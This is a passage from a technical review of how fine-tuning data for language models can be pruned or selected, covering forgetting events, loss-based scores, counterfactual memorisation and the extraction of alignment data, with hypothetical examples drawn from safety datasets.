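Forgetting events can at least be counted in language models that work as classifiers. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on 392,703 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first. Only 17,748 pairs, or 4.5%, were forgettable, meaning that BERT either forgot them at least once during training or never learned them. A much simpler model that ignored word order had 63,390 forgettable pairs.

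Training on the forgettable pairs alone gave poor results. Forgettable examples were also a small minority in MNIST and were not enough on their own there either, although Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues contrast their result with the findings on images. The forgettable pairs were useful as a supplement, and many of them broke a misleading pattern in the data, that sentences which share many words usually follow from each other. After normal training, the researchers trained BERT again on the simpler model's 63,390 forgettable pairs. This raised accuracy on a test designed to expose the misleading pattern from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions by about one point. The same number of random pairs raised accuracy on the special test only to 63.6%.

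Alignment fine-tuning is harder to study through forgetting events, partly because it often makes only one to three passes through the data. A forgetting event occurs when the model gets an example right and later gets it wrong, so counting one requires checking the example at least twice. Two hundred passes allow up to 100 events per example, but three passes allow only one, and a single pass allows none. The developer could test the model on the whole dataset at extra points during training, but that takes more compute.

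"Right" also has no obvious meaning for an open-ended answer. One could count an example as right when the model gives the training answer at least a certain probability, or when it ranks the chosen answer of a preference pair above the rejected one. The learned step is a related measure for such pairs. One could also grade an answer the model writes, but chance would then produce false forgetting events. A model that refuses a harmful request 90% of the time will refuse on one check and fail to refuse on the next 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), which would count as forgetting even if no parameter had changed.

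Another problem is that the model is already competent when fine-tuning starts. An example that preserves a behaviour and one that does nothing would both count as unforgettable, so forgetting events could not be used to distinguish them.

Nobody seems to have published a count of forgetting events over repeated passes through instruction, safety or preference data, so the claim that a developer can safely delete the unforgettable examples from an alignment dataset is untested.

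### The nearest evidence from safety and preference data

Several studies instead measure forgetting between two stages of training. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained aligned models on a mixture of unsafe examples, safe examples and ordinary tasks, and then on safe examples only. They scored each output by how many words it shared with the training answer, rather than as right or wrong, and called the drop in this score the forgetting rate. LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, forgot the unsafe examples much more than the others, while the smallest model, with about 330 million, forgot all kinds about equally.

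Zhao and colleagues used forgetting rates to filter the data. They deleted every example with a rate above 0.1 and retrained the original aligned model on the rest. The bias score, where 0 means no bias, was 0.57 after training on the unfiltered mixture and 0.08 after training on the filtered one. A toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.11, and performance on ordinary questions did not get worse.

However, the forgetting rate depended heavily on the later data. When the safe examples dealt with a different kind of harm from the unsafe ones, the model forgot the unsafe examples no faster than the ordinary tasks. The filter therefore finds examples that conflict with the later training. This is useful for removing bad examples, but a low forgetting rate is not evidence that an example is redundant.

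In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs for one goal and then for another. Before and after the second stage, they measured how strongly the model favoured the chosen answer in held-out pairs for the first goal. When the model learned helpfulness first and harmlessness second, its preference weakened on about 60% of the helpfulness pairs, and weakened most where it had been strongest. In another dataset, with instruction-following and honesty as the two goals, the strongest preferences grew the most.

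So later training may weaken a model's preference even on pairs that were easy for it. This isn't a forgetting event if the model still ranks the two answers correctly. Some of the weakening could also be regression to the mean, because any group selected for extreme values tends to look less extreme when measured again.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted how often answers changed from right to wrong, but on test questions rather than training examples. They compared almost 30 models with their versions from before a stage of further training. A model that guesses both times on yes-or-no questions will seem to forget a quarter of them just by chance. After correcting for this, they found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of questions about culture and general knowledge.

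### Predicting what a fine-tuned model will forget

A developer who could predict which earlier examples a model would forget during a round of fine-tuning would know which ones to keep in the training mix. Jin and Ren (2024) studied this in *What Will My Model Forget?*, using instruction-tuned models of up to 3 billion parameters. They corrected one mistake at a time by training the model on that example for a few dozen steps, then checked which earlier examples it now got wrong.

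The damage can look arbitrary. In one case, correcting a question about research methods made the model misjudge whether two questions about losing weight quickly were duplicates. The correction lowered the scores of "not" and "duplicates", which did not affect the research question because neither word was a plausible answer to it. Part of the change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words were almost tied, and reversed their order.

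Jin and Ren trained a small model to predict whether correcting a model on one example would make it forget another, using representations of the two examples. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the forgotten examples and wrongly flags few others. On BART0, which has 400 million parameters, their predictor scored 67, compared with 56 for a simple rule that flags examples the model had often forgotten after earlier corrections. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 43 and 41. Much of the predictable forgetting therefore comes from some examples being easily forgotten whatever the model learns next, as Toneva and colleagues had found for images.

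Even imperfect predictions of forgetting were useful. After a series of corrections, BART0 lost 9.3% of its accuracy on earlier examples. Mixing random earlier examples into the training reduced this drop to 5.8%, and mixing in those the model was predicted to forget reduced it to 1.6%.

In a follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) studied whole tasks instead of single corrections. They fine-tuned OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured how much each task raised the loss on about 140,000 earlier training documents. They put the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. The simplest description of the table treats each entry as one number for the task multiplied by one number for the document, which means the same documents are always forgotten most.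 This description explained more than half of the variation, and adding two more such products raised the share to at least 69%. Newer models had more complicated patterns.

Similarity between the task and the document explained almost none of the forgetting. Measures based on shared words, internal representations or gradients all had correlations with forgetting below 0.1 in absolute value. This is surprising because Ren and Sutherland's formula includes a similarity factor, but the formula covers one small training step, and these models had finished a whole round of fine-tuning.

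Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested that explanation more directly. They measured how small parameter changes affected a model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one on each of 64 facts. They then built a linear model from these measurements, and its predictions for other small changes had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects. But all five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the linear model failed. In the smallest language model they used, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the linear model.

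The measurements could still show that some facts were safe. Su and Zhang derived an upper limit on the probability that the model forgets a given fact. The limit applies only if the fact's sensitivity to updates changes by less than its distance from being forgotten. It held in all 112 conditions they first analysed and in 43 new ones. A simpler version that ignored changes in sensitivity covered more facts but failed in 14 of the 112 conditions. The runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent. With Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the responses stopped being proportional to the changes after about ten steps.

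## Does pruning by loss beat choosing at random?

Counting forgetting events takes many passes through the data. Ranking examples by their loss, or by the size of their gradient, at one point in training takes less compute. Any such ranking has to beat random selection, which needs no scoring and roughly keeps the dataset's original proportions. If 1,000 of 100,000 examples are refusals to poison a pet, a random tenth will contain about 100 of them. On the large, mixed collections that developers use for instruction tuning (SFT on requests of all kinds), most loss-based scores do worse than random selection. They do better on some small datasets, but part of that advantage comes from how researchers set up the comparisons.

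### Error norm and gradient norm

Two early scores come from work on image classifiers. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, defined them like this:

error norm (EL2N) = average of ‖p − y‖

gradient norm (GraNd) = average of ‖g‖

Here p lists the probabilities the network gives to each class, y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to all the parameters. The bars denote a vector's length, and the average is over several networks with different random starts. If a network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.95 and one other class the remaining 0.05, the error norm is 0.07. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is 1.34, close to the maximum of 1.41.

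The numbers in p − y are the pushes from supervised fine-tuning with their signs reversed, so a high error norm means a strong push on the network's scores. If an example has a low gradient norm, leaving it out of one gradient step would hardly change the loss on any other example. Leaving out an example with a high gradient norm may also have little effect, because the gradients of different examples can cancel out.

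Paul and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy by scoring images with error norms measured early in training. They also reported at first that gradient norms worked before any training, but this came from a software bug and they have corrected it. When they kept only 40% of the images, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring ones, and more when some labels were wrong. Accuracy fell sharply under extreme pruning, probably because whole kinds of image had disappeared from the training set. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% or less of a dataset, where most such methods do worse than random selection.

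### What a high loss can mean

A high loss doesn't show whether an example is worth keeping. For instance, four alignment examples could have the same high loss: a recipe for poisoning a dog, mislabelled as a good answer; the dataset's only case of an AI agent admitting that it deleted a customer's files; an ordinary refusal written in rhyming couplets; and a careful answer to a veterinary student's question about toxic doses. A developer would want to delete the recipe, keep the admission and the veterinary answer, and probably drop the couplets, but all four would rank the same by loss. A low loss is ambiguous too, because stock phrases can bring down the average even when the loss is high on the few words that determine whether the model refuses.

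Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tried to separate these cases with a second model, the reference model, which they trained only on held-out data of the same kind. (This isn't the reference model of DPO.) Their score is:

reducible loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

Suppose the model in training has a loss of 4.0 on the mislabelled recipe and the reference model has a loss of 3.9, since nothing in the held-out data would lead it to expect such an answer. The reducible loss is the difference, only 0.1. A refusal the model has already learned might score 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, and an ordinary example it hasn't learned yet might score 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9. At each step, the software draws a large batch at random and trains only on the highest-scoring tenth.

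The final accuracies show how much wrong labels matter. Clothing-1M contains a million clothing photos with labels scraped from the web, and SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Random order | Highest loss | Highest gradient norm | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 61% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% random labels | 85% | 28% | 23% | 91% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 64% | 72% |
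| SST-2 | 90% | 87% | 91% | 92% |

Choosing the examples with the highest loss beat random order on clean CIFAR-10 but collapsed once a tenth of the labels were random. Choosing by reducible loss won in all four cases, though it takes more computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a later comparison of efficient training methods, lists three extra steps: training the reference model, running it once over the whole training set, and computing additional losses to choose each batch.

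The subtraction also penalises rare examples. If no AI agent in the held-out data admits a mistake, the reference model will have a high loss on the example about the deleted files, so the reducible loss will be low and training may skip it. Mindermann and colleagues count this as an advantage because unusual examples are less likely to come up in a test, but in safety work the rare situation may matter most. To avoid unfairness to minority groups, they suggest choosing held-out data that represents everything the model should do well, which might also help here.

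### Two scores for fine-tuning data

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much an instruction helps a model to predict the answer:

IFD = perplexity of the answer given the instruction / perplexity of the answer alone

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. If the instruction lowers the average loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the IFD is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If it lowers the loss only to 1.95, the IFD is 0.95. Developers who use this score keep the examples with the highest values below 1, on the theory that the model still has to learn how the instruction relates to the answer. They discard examples with values of 1 or more, because the instruction doesn't help the model predict the answer.

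*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) found that the IFD score can depend on trivial details. In one example, replacing "average" with "mean" in an instruction made the score drop sharply. The paper also found that about 22% of the answer tokens in a common dataset were almost equally probable with and without the instruction. For instance, "Einstein" is likely after "famous scientist" and "Albert", whatever the question was. An answer made up entirely of such tokens would have an IFD close to 1, so generic text can rank among the most valuable examples.

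The cut-off at 1 could cause a different problem for safety data. A base model that tends to comply with harmful requests may assign a refusal a lower probability after the request than with no request. The filter would then discard the refusal because the model hasn't learned it.

Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, group examples instead of ranking them. They train a small model, record each example's loss at several points in training, and cluster the examples whose losses rise and fall together. Their software then goes through the clusters from smallest to largest, each time dividing the remaining budget equally among the remaining clusters. With a budget of 300 and clusters of 20, 400 and 4,000 examples, it takes all 20 from the smallest and a random 140 from each of the others. A cluster of a thousand near-identical refusals would therefore lose most of its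 examples, while a small cluster of unusual examples would survive.

Yang and colleagues prove that examples with similar loss curves also have similar gradients, under certain assumptions, including that the small and the large model have similar loss curves. Two unrelated examples could still share a curve by coincidence, but when they grouped examples by curve, a single topic dominated most of the clusters. They used a model of 70 million parameters to choose 30,000 of the 262,040 problems in MathInstruct, a mathematics dataset. A model of 410 million parameters trained on those problems did better than one trained on the full set. At that size, none of the rival selection methods beat random choice.

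### Hard examples when data are plentiful, easy ones when they are scarce

None of these scores settles which end of the ranking to keep. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out the answer for the perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers. In their setting, a "teacher" splits random points into two classes with a flat boundary, and a "student" has to find that boundary from labelled points. An example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. Examples with smaller margins are harder.

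Which examples are best to keep depends on the number of examples per parameter. When there are many, the student quickly learns roughly where the boundary is, and only points close to it help locate it more precisely. When there are few, the student can learn the boundary's rough direction from the easy points, while the hard ones can cause overfitting. Keeping the hardest examples is then worse than choosing at random. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal in a deep network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. They suggest that Toneva and colleagues and Paul and colleagues missed it because they started from large datasets.

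The ranking also has to be accurate. In practice nobody knows the true boundary, so the margins come from a roughly trained student. If the student's boundary is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the examples has no benefit, even with unlimited data. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, only a few of the tested scores matched full training with about 80% of the images. Every score worsened the imbalance between classes, which had to be corrected to avoid losing accuracy.

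Alignment datasets are often small, and even a large one can have few examples of a particular behaviour. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples of refusing to poison a pet and 20 of admitting a mistake. Keeping the hardest tenth overall might work well for the refusals, but it might leave only two peculiar admissions and none of the plain ones that show what the behaviour is. Under the theory, it would be better to keep hard refusals and easy admissions, which a single cut-off can't do.

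However, the perceptron has no pretraining. Sorscher and colleagues took a network already trained on millions of other images and fine-tuned it on only 10% of CIFAR-10. It did at least as well as when fine-tuned on the whole set. Twenty examples may be plenty if pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs to admit a mistake. There is no agreed way to calculate the perceptron's ratio of examples to parameters for a pretrained language model, so a developer has to find the turning point by experiment.

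### A test on millions of examples

Most studies of instruction data choose about 10,000 examples from 100,000 or 200,000. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected up to 2.5 million from pools of up to 5.8 million. Their main pool contained everything the developers of an open model, Tülu 2, had considered using, with only exact duplicates removed. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each selection and averaged seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, reading, programming and general chat:

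| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model representations (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Medium loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

The first two columns use a separate selection and model for each test, while the last column uses a single model for all seven tests.

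All three loss-based methods did worse than random selection in every column. When choosing 10,000 examples, they also did worse with the larger pool than with the smaller one. A likely reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but the top 0.2% of the large one, and a more extreme cut selects a higher proportion of errors and oddities.

A model trained on 326,000 examples selected by IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat answers, against 43.2 with balanced random selection. But on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, it scored 17.0 against 87.9. Ivison and colleagues point out that IFD favours particular sources of data, and that training on text from GPT models helps on AlpacaEval.

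RDS+, the method that continued to perform well, doesn't use loss. It runs each example through the pretrained model and takes a weighted average of the last layer's activations. It does the same for a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions from the target tests, then cycles through the questions, adding the training example most similar to each one. Training on 326,000 examples selected this way, about 6% of the pool, worked about as well as training on the whole pool. Counting the computing time for selection, RDS+ became worthwhile only when selecting roughly that many examples.

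The comparison somewhat favors RDS+, because it uses questions like those in the tests and the loss scores don't. When Ivison and colleagues instead used questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the RDS+ average fell to 47.8, barely above balanced random selection. Questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, gave 50.4. But with a newer model and pool, Arena Hard questions gave only 67.3, while random selection reached 74.7. RDS+ seems to work if the developer can give examples in advance of what the model should be good at. None of the seven tests measured safety.

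### When 5% beats the whole

Other recent results look much better for loss scores. Fu and colleagues chose 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4. Their own method, T-SHIRT, is a version of IFD that ignores tokens unaffected by the instruction and prefers examples whose score stays high under small disturbances. These are the averages over eight tests:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
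|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.2 | 52.5 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 49.7 |
| 5% with the longest answers | 46.8 | 56.9 |
| 5% with the highest IFD | 46.9 | 56.8 |
| 5% chosen by T-SHIRT (best version) | 47.7 | 57.6 |

Part of the gain over the full dataset probably comes from training less. Every model made three passes through its data in batches of 128, which is about 1,200 gradient steps for the full set and 61 for a 5% subset. If long training on mediocre answers damages what the model learned in pretraining, any small subset will look good. The random 5% beat the full set on Llama. On Qwen it won seven of the eight tests and lost only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 33 against the full set's 77. T-SHIRT's lead over random selection on Qwen is 7.9 points with GSM8K and 1.4 without it. Selecting the longest answers worked about as well as IFD.

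Unequal training can also make a subset look better in the opposite way. Yang and colleagues trained a model on their 30,000 mathematics problems for as many steps as on the full set, so it trained on each problem about 26 times instead of three. When they trained larger models for the same number of passes over the subset as over the full data, they used half the dataset to get comparable results. Using half the data is still a useful saving, but a much smaller one than using 11%.

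Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selected 10% of each of two datasets, Alpaca-GPT-4 and WizardLM. They measured how much putting each candidate in the prompt lowered the IFD of related examples, then picked the most helpful candidates while avoiding near-duplicates. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, models trained on these subsets beat models trained on the full datasets, as did models trained on subsets of high-IFD examples. But the main comparisons include no random subset, so it's hard to know how much the selection contributed.

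The result also depends on the judge. For Llama trained on WizardLM, the 10% subset won the comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for judges' preference for long answers, its win rate was 13.1%, compared with 14.8% for the full dataset. In a separate experiment on medical questions, Han and Huang did include a random baseline. Their 30% subset beat a random 30% in all six comparisons, often by a wide margin, but beat the full dataset in only three. Selection may work better for teaching a style of answering than for teaching facts, since dropping an example can remove a fact from the dataset altogether.

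Their results also indicate how well an example's difficulty predicts its helpfulness to other examples. Rankings by IFD and by helpfulness had correlations of 0.39 and 0.26 on the two datasets. (The abstract describes the relationship as negative, but these figures are positive.) Only 10% to 14% of the examples in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other.

The pools also differed. Alpaca-GPT-4 has answers from one strong model in a fairly uniform style, and Han and Huang filtered WizardLM for quality before selecting from it. The pool in the large-scale test mixed many sources of uneven quality. As in the experiments with random labels, preferring high scores does the most harm when many high-scoring examples are bad. So the two sets of results don't really contradict each other. A loss score may help trim a small, clean dataset but is a poor way to find good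 examples in a large, messy one.

### Answers the model already finds probable

Most of these methods treat a high loss as a sign that an example is worth training on. GRAPE, the method in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025), favors low loss instead, but uses it to choose among several answers to the same instruction. It keeps every instruction and selects the answer to which the base model gives the highest probability.

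GRAPE, which trains a model on the answers to which that model assigns the highest probability, was first tested on about 80,800 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. Several models wrote solutions, and a filter removed those with wrong final answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 on the tests when trained on the solutions GRAPE chose, 38.8 with solutions from the strongest model, which had 405 billion parameters, and 36.8 with the dataset's original solutions. Training on three times as many solutions, chosen at random, gave 31.7. On a pool of real fine-tuning data, GRAPE beat training on 4.5 times as much data by up to 6.1 points, and choosing the least probable answers hurt performance.

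Probable answers can be better training examples even if their low loss produces a small update, because two correct answers to the same problem can teach the same method and differ mainly in wording and layout. When the answer is improbable, much of the training goes into learning its wording. Zhang and colleagues argue that answers close to the model's own style also do less damage to what it learned in pretraining. The finding doesn't imply that a developer should keep the instructions that are easiest for a model, because GRAPE never compares one instruction with another.

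For safety data, a developer could collect several good refusals of the same request and train on the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. Someone would first have to check that every candidate is a good refusal. If a request asks how to poison a dog, the base model may well assign the highest probability to an answer that explains how, and GRAPE will select that answer if it is in the pool.

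## Which examples does a model memorise, and does it need to?

Counterfactual memorisation is how much better a model does on an example when that example was in its training set than when it was not. Unlike a loss score, it shows whether the model would get the example right without training on it. By this measure, image classifiers memorise many unusual pictures, and they are less accurate when trained without them. The same could be true of rare kinds of harmful request in safety data, but nobody seems to have tested it.

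### Reciting a text and memorising it

Researchers often test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Models are much more likely to do this when the text is duplicated in the training data. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite an experiment in which removing near-duplicates cut the amount of memorised text in models' output by a factor of ten.

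But the test also counts text that a model could have guessed. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" just because that is a common placeholder name. The paper compares how probable each continuation is after its own opening with how probable it is after random openings from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test counts as memorised were just common text.

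Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, avoid this problem by comparing models that trained on a text x with models that did not:

memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x for which the model's top guess is right. With invented accuracies, three fine-tuning examples might score like this:

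| Example | Trained with it | Trained without it | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a thousand refusals to poison a pet | 96% | 95% | 0.01 |
| The only admission of deleting a customer's files | 80% | 45% | 0.35 |
| An answer garbled by a formatting error | 12% | 9% | 0.03 |

The refusal scores low because the model can recite it almost perfectly even without training on that copy. The garbled answer also scores low, because the model can't learn it. Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in web text. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). The hardest documents also scored low.

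Training a separate model without each document would take millions of runs. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models trained on each document and 300 did not, so comparing the two groups gave every document a score. News items written from a template about stock options scored about 0.04, and an announcement typed in capital letters scored 0.65. Reports of specific events usually scored in between. Even after 60 passes through the data, 85% of the documents in a news collection had never scored above 0.2.

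### Why a learner might have to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorising odd examples can be necessary when many cases are rare, even though fitting every outlier seems likely to make a learner do worse on new cases.

Suppose the data contain many kinds of case, and the learner can't predict the right answer for a kind until it has trained on at least one example of it. In a training set of n examples, some kinds will appear exactly once. Such a kind might make up about one in n future cases, so getting it right would lower the error rate by about 1/n. Or it might be an outlier so rare that memorising it gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell which from a single example, so it can only learn the useful kinds by memorising the outliers as well.

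Feldman turns this into a lower limit on the error rate:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off training examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in training. Feldman calculates τ for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the minimum. The minimum is about 15% if there are ten possible answers. If few kinds have a frequency near 1/n, τ is tiny and memorising barely lowers the error rate.

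The argument also applies to some wrong labels. When a kind of example appears only once, its label is the best available guess, even though it may be wrong. Memorising a wrong label can do harm when there are many other examples of the same kind, because they show that the label is wrong.

### The test on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument by training 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100. They scored each image by how much training on it raised the probability that a network would label it correctly. About 32% of the ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorised images included mislabelled ones.

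If the argument is right, memorised images should also help with particular test images of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image where including the first in training raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, which involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those appeared in only one pair. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from those 888 images.

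Some of the benefit of memorisation comes from flaws in the datasets. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same session, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set of photos.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check the theory on language tasks. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, showed that a network can combine memorised examples. Their networks had to add up the values of three handwritten characters, some of which appeared only once in training. A network that processed each character separately could do this even when two of the three were one-off characters, as long as it had memorised the training data. A network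 that processed all three as one picture did much worse, so the benefit depends on the network's design.

### Does the argument apply to safety data?

A safety dataset probably has many examples of common kinds of harmful request, but only one or two examples each of many rare kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds, such as forging a ship's safety certificate, and each makes up one in 150,000 of the harmful requests people make. If a developer draws 150,000 harmful requests at random, about 370 of these rare kinds will appear exactly once and another 370 won't appear at all.

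If Feldman's assumptions hold, the model has to memorise the 370 one-off examples to handle requests of those kinds safely. Failing to memorise them would raise the unsafe rate by at most 0.25 percentage points. A safety test with 1,000 random prompts would contain only two or three such requests, so it could easily miss the difference, though a single failure on a rare request might be serious.

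The assumption that nothing but the example itself predicts the right answer is doubtful for a pretrained model. Its pretraining data covers forgery, so examples of refusing to forge passports may be enough to teach it to refuse to forge a ship's certificate. The assumption is more plausible for exceptions to a pattern. A veterinary student's question about toxic doses deserves an answer, but it resembles a request to poison a dog, so examples of refusing poisoning requests would teach the model to refuse the student too.

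One of Feldman and Zhang's experiments suggests that earlier training can greatly reduce how much a model memorises later. They retrained only the last layer of a network that had already trained on all of CIFAR-100, using random subsets of the same data. By their threshold of 0.25, it memorised 38 images, compared with 18,099 for networks trained from scratch. The earlier layers already represented unusual images much like others of the same class, so the last layer had little left to memorise. Pretraining might similarly leave a model less to memorise about harmful requests, but the comparison is loose because Feldman and Zhang's network had already trained on the same images with the same labels.

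To test the hypothesis, a developer could fine-tune several hundred models on random subsets of a safety dataset and score how strongly each example is memorised. If the hypothesis is right, removing the most memorised examples should make the model worse on rare kinds of request than removing the same number at random. The closest existing work is *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025), which fine-tuned an aligned model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data. During this training, the researchers counted how often the model's answer to each of its original safety examples changed from safe to harmful. Some answers changed and others never did, but the count doesn't show whether the examples whose answers changed were rare or whether the model had memorised them.

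### How memorisation develops during training

If a model needs to memorise rare examples, it also has to retain them while it trains on everything else. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and pretraining data. It counts a sequence as memorised if the model, given the sequence's first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. It calls these sequences recited if they have more than five copies in the training data, and recollected if they have five or fewer.

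They split each training step into parts, such as the update from the sequence itself, the update from the other data, and weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly. Each part affects the loss on the sequence like this:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss to parameter changes) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the sequence's loss fastest. If alignment is positive, the update helps the model learn the sequence, and if it is negative, the model forgets some of it.

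In the one-billion-parameter model, updates from the sequence itself had an average alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for sequences the model never memorised. From step 256 onwards, updates from other data had a negative alignment with recited sequences that kept falling until training ended. Weight decay also worked against the recited sequences. The model therefore kept partly forgetting them and needed repeated copies to restore them. For recollected sequences, the alignment with other data stayed near zero, so a few copies were enough.

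This doesn't mean that rare examples are generally safe from forgetting. The recollected group contains only rare sequences that the finished model could still reproduce, so it excludes any that later training erased. The analysis also covers just 32 sequences per group and simulates updates at saved checkpoints.

Model size also affects memorisation. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and found that larger ones needed fewer passes to predict 90% of the training tokens correctly, and forgot less. Eichin and colleagues confirm that larger models forget less, but report that their results contradict the claim that larger models memorise faster. The two studies measure different things, since Tirumala and colleagues count every correctly predicted token as memorised, including those a model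 could predict without having trained on the text.

### Recovering alignment data from open models

Pythia has only been through pretraining, but models can also reproduce their fine-tuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with only the special markers that begin a user's turn in a chat. Such markers usually appear only in fine-tuning. The researchers generated a million samples this way, then searched the model's 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each sample.

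Barbero and colleagues measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and counted a sample as memorised if it scored 0.95 or more. One sample repeated a maths problem from the training set with different wrong options. It scored 0.986 on embeddings but only 0.70 on character matching, below the usual threshold of 0.9. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine tenths of the data that can be extracted. They report the scores as distributions rather than as one overall rate. The model reproduced some examples much more closely than others, especially those that had several versions in the dataset or resembled earlier training data.

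The extracted data also worked as training data. On most of eight tests, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 930,000 extracted samples did about as well as one trained on the original set, though it scored 50% instead of 66% on following instructions. However, Barbero and colleagues' measure doesn't test whether a model would have produced a match without training on the matching example. A model trained on many similar maths problems might write a near-copy of one it had never encountered, so a match doesn't prove that the example changed the model.

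Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, did use a control model that had not trained on the examples. They compared several ways of training on synthetic Python code:

| How the model trained on the examples | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Direct training on preferences (IPO, a relative of DPO) | 18.2% to 19.5% |
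| Only through a reward model, which learns to score answers | 0.9% |
| As prompts in reinforcement learning | under 0.5% |

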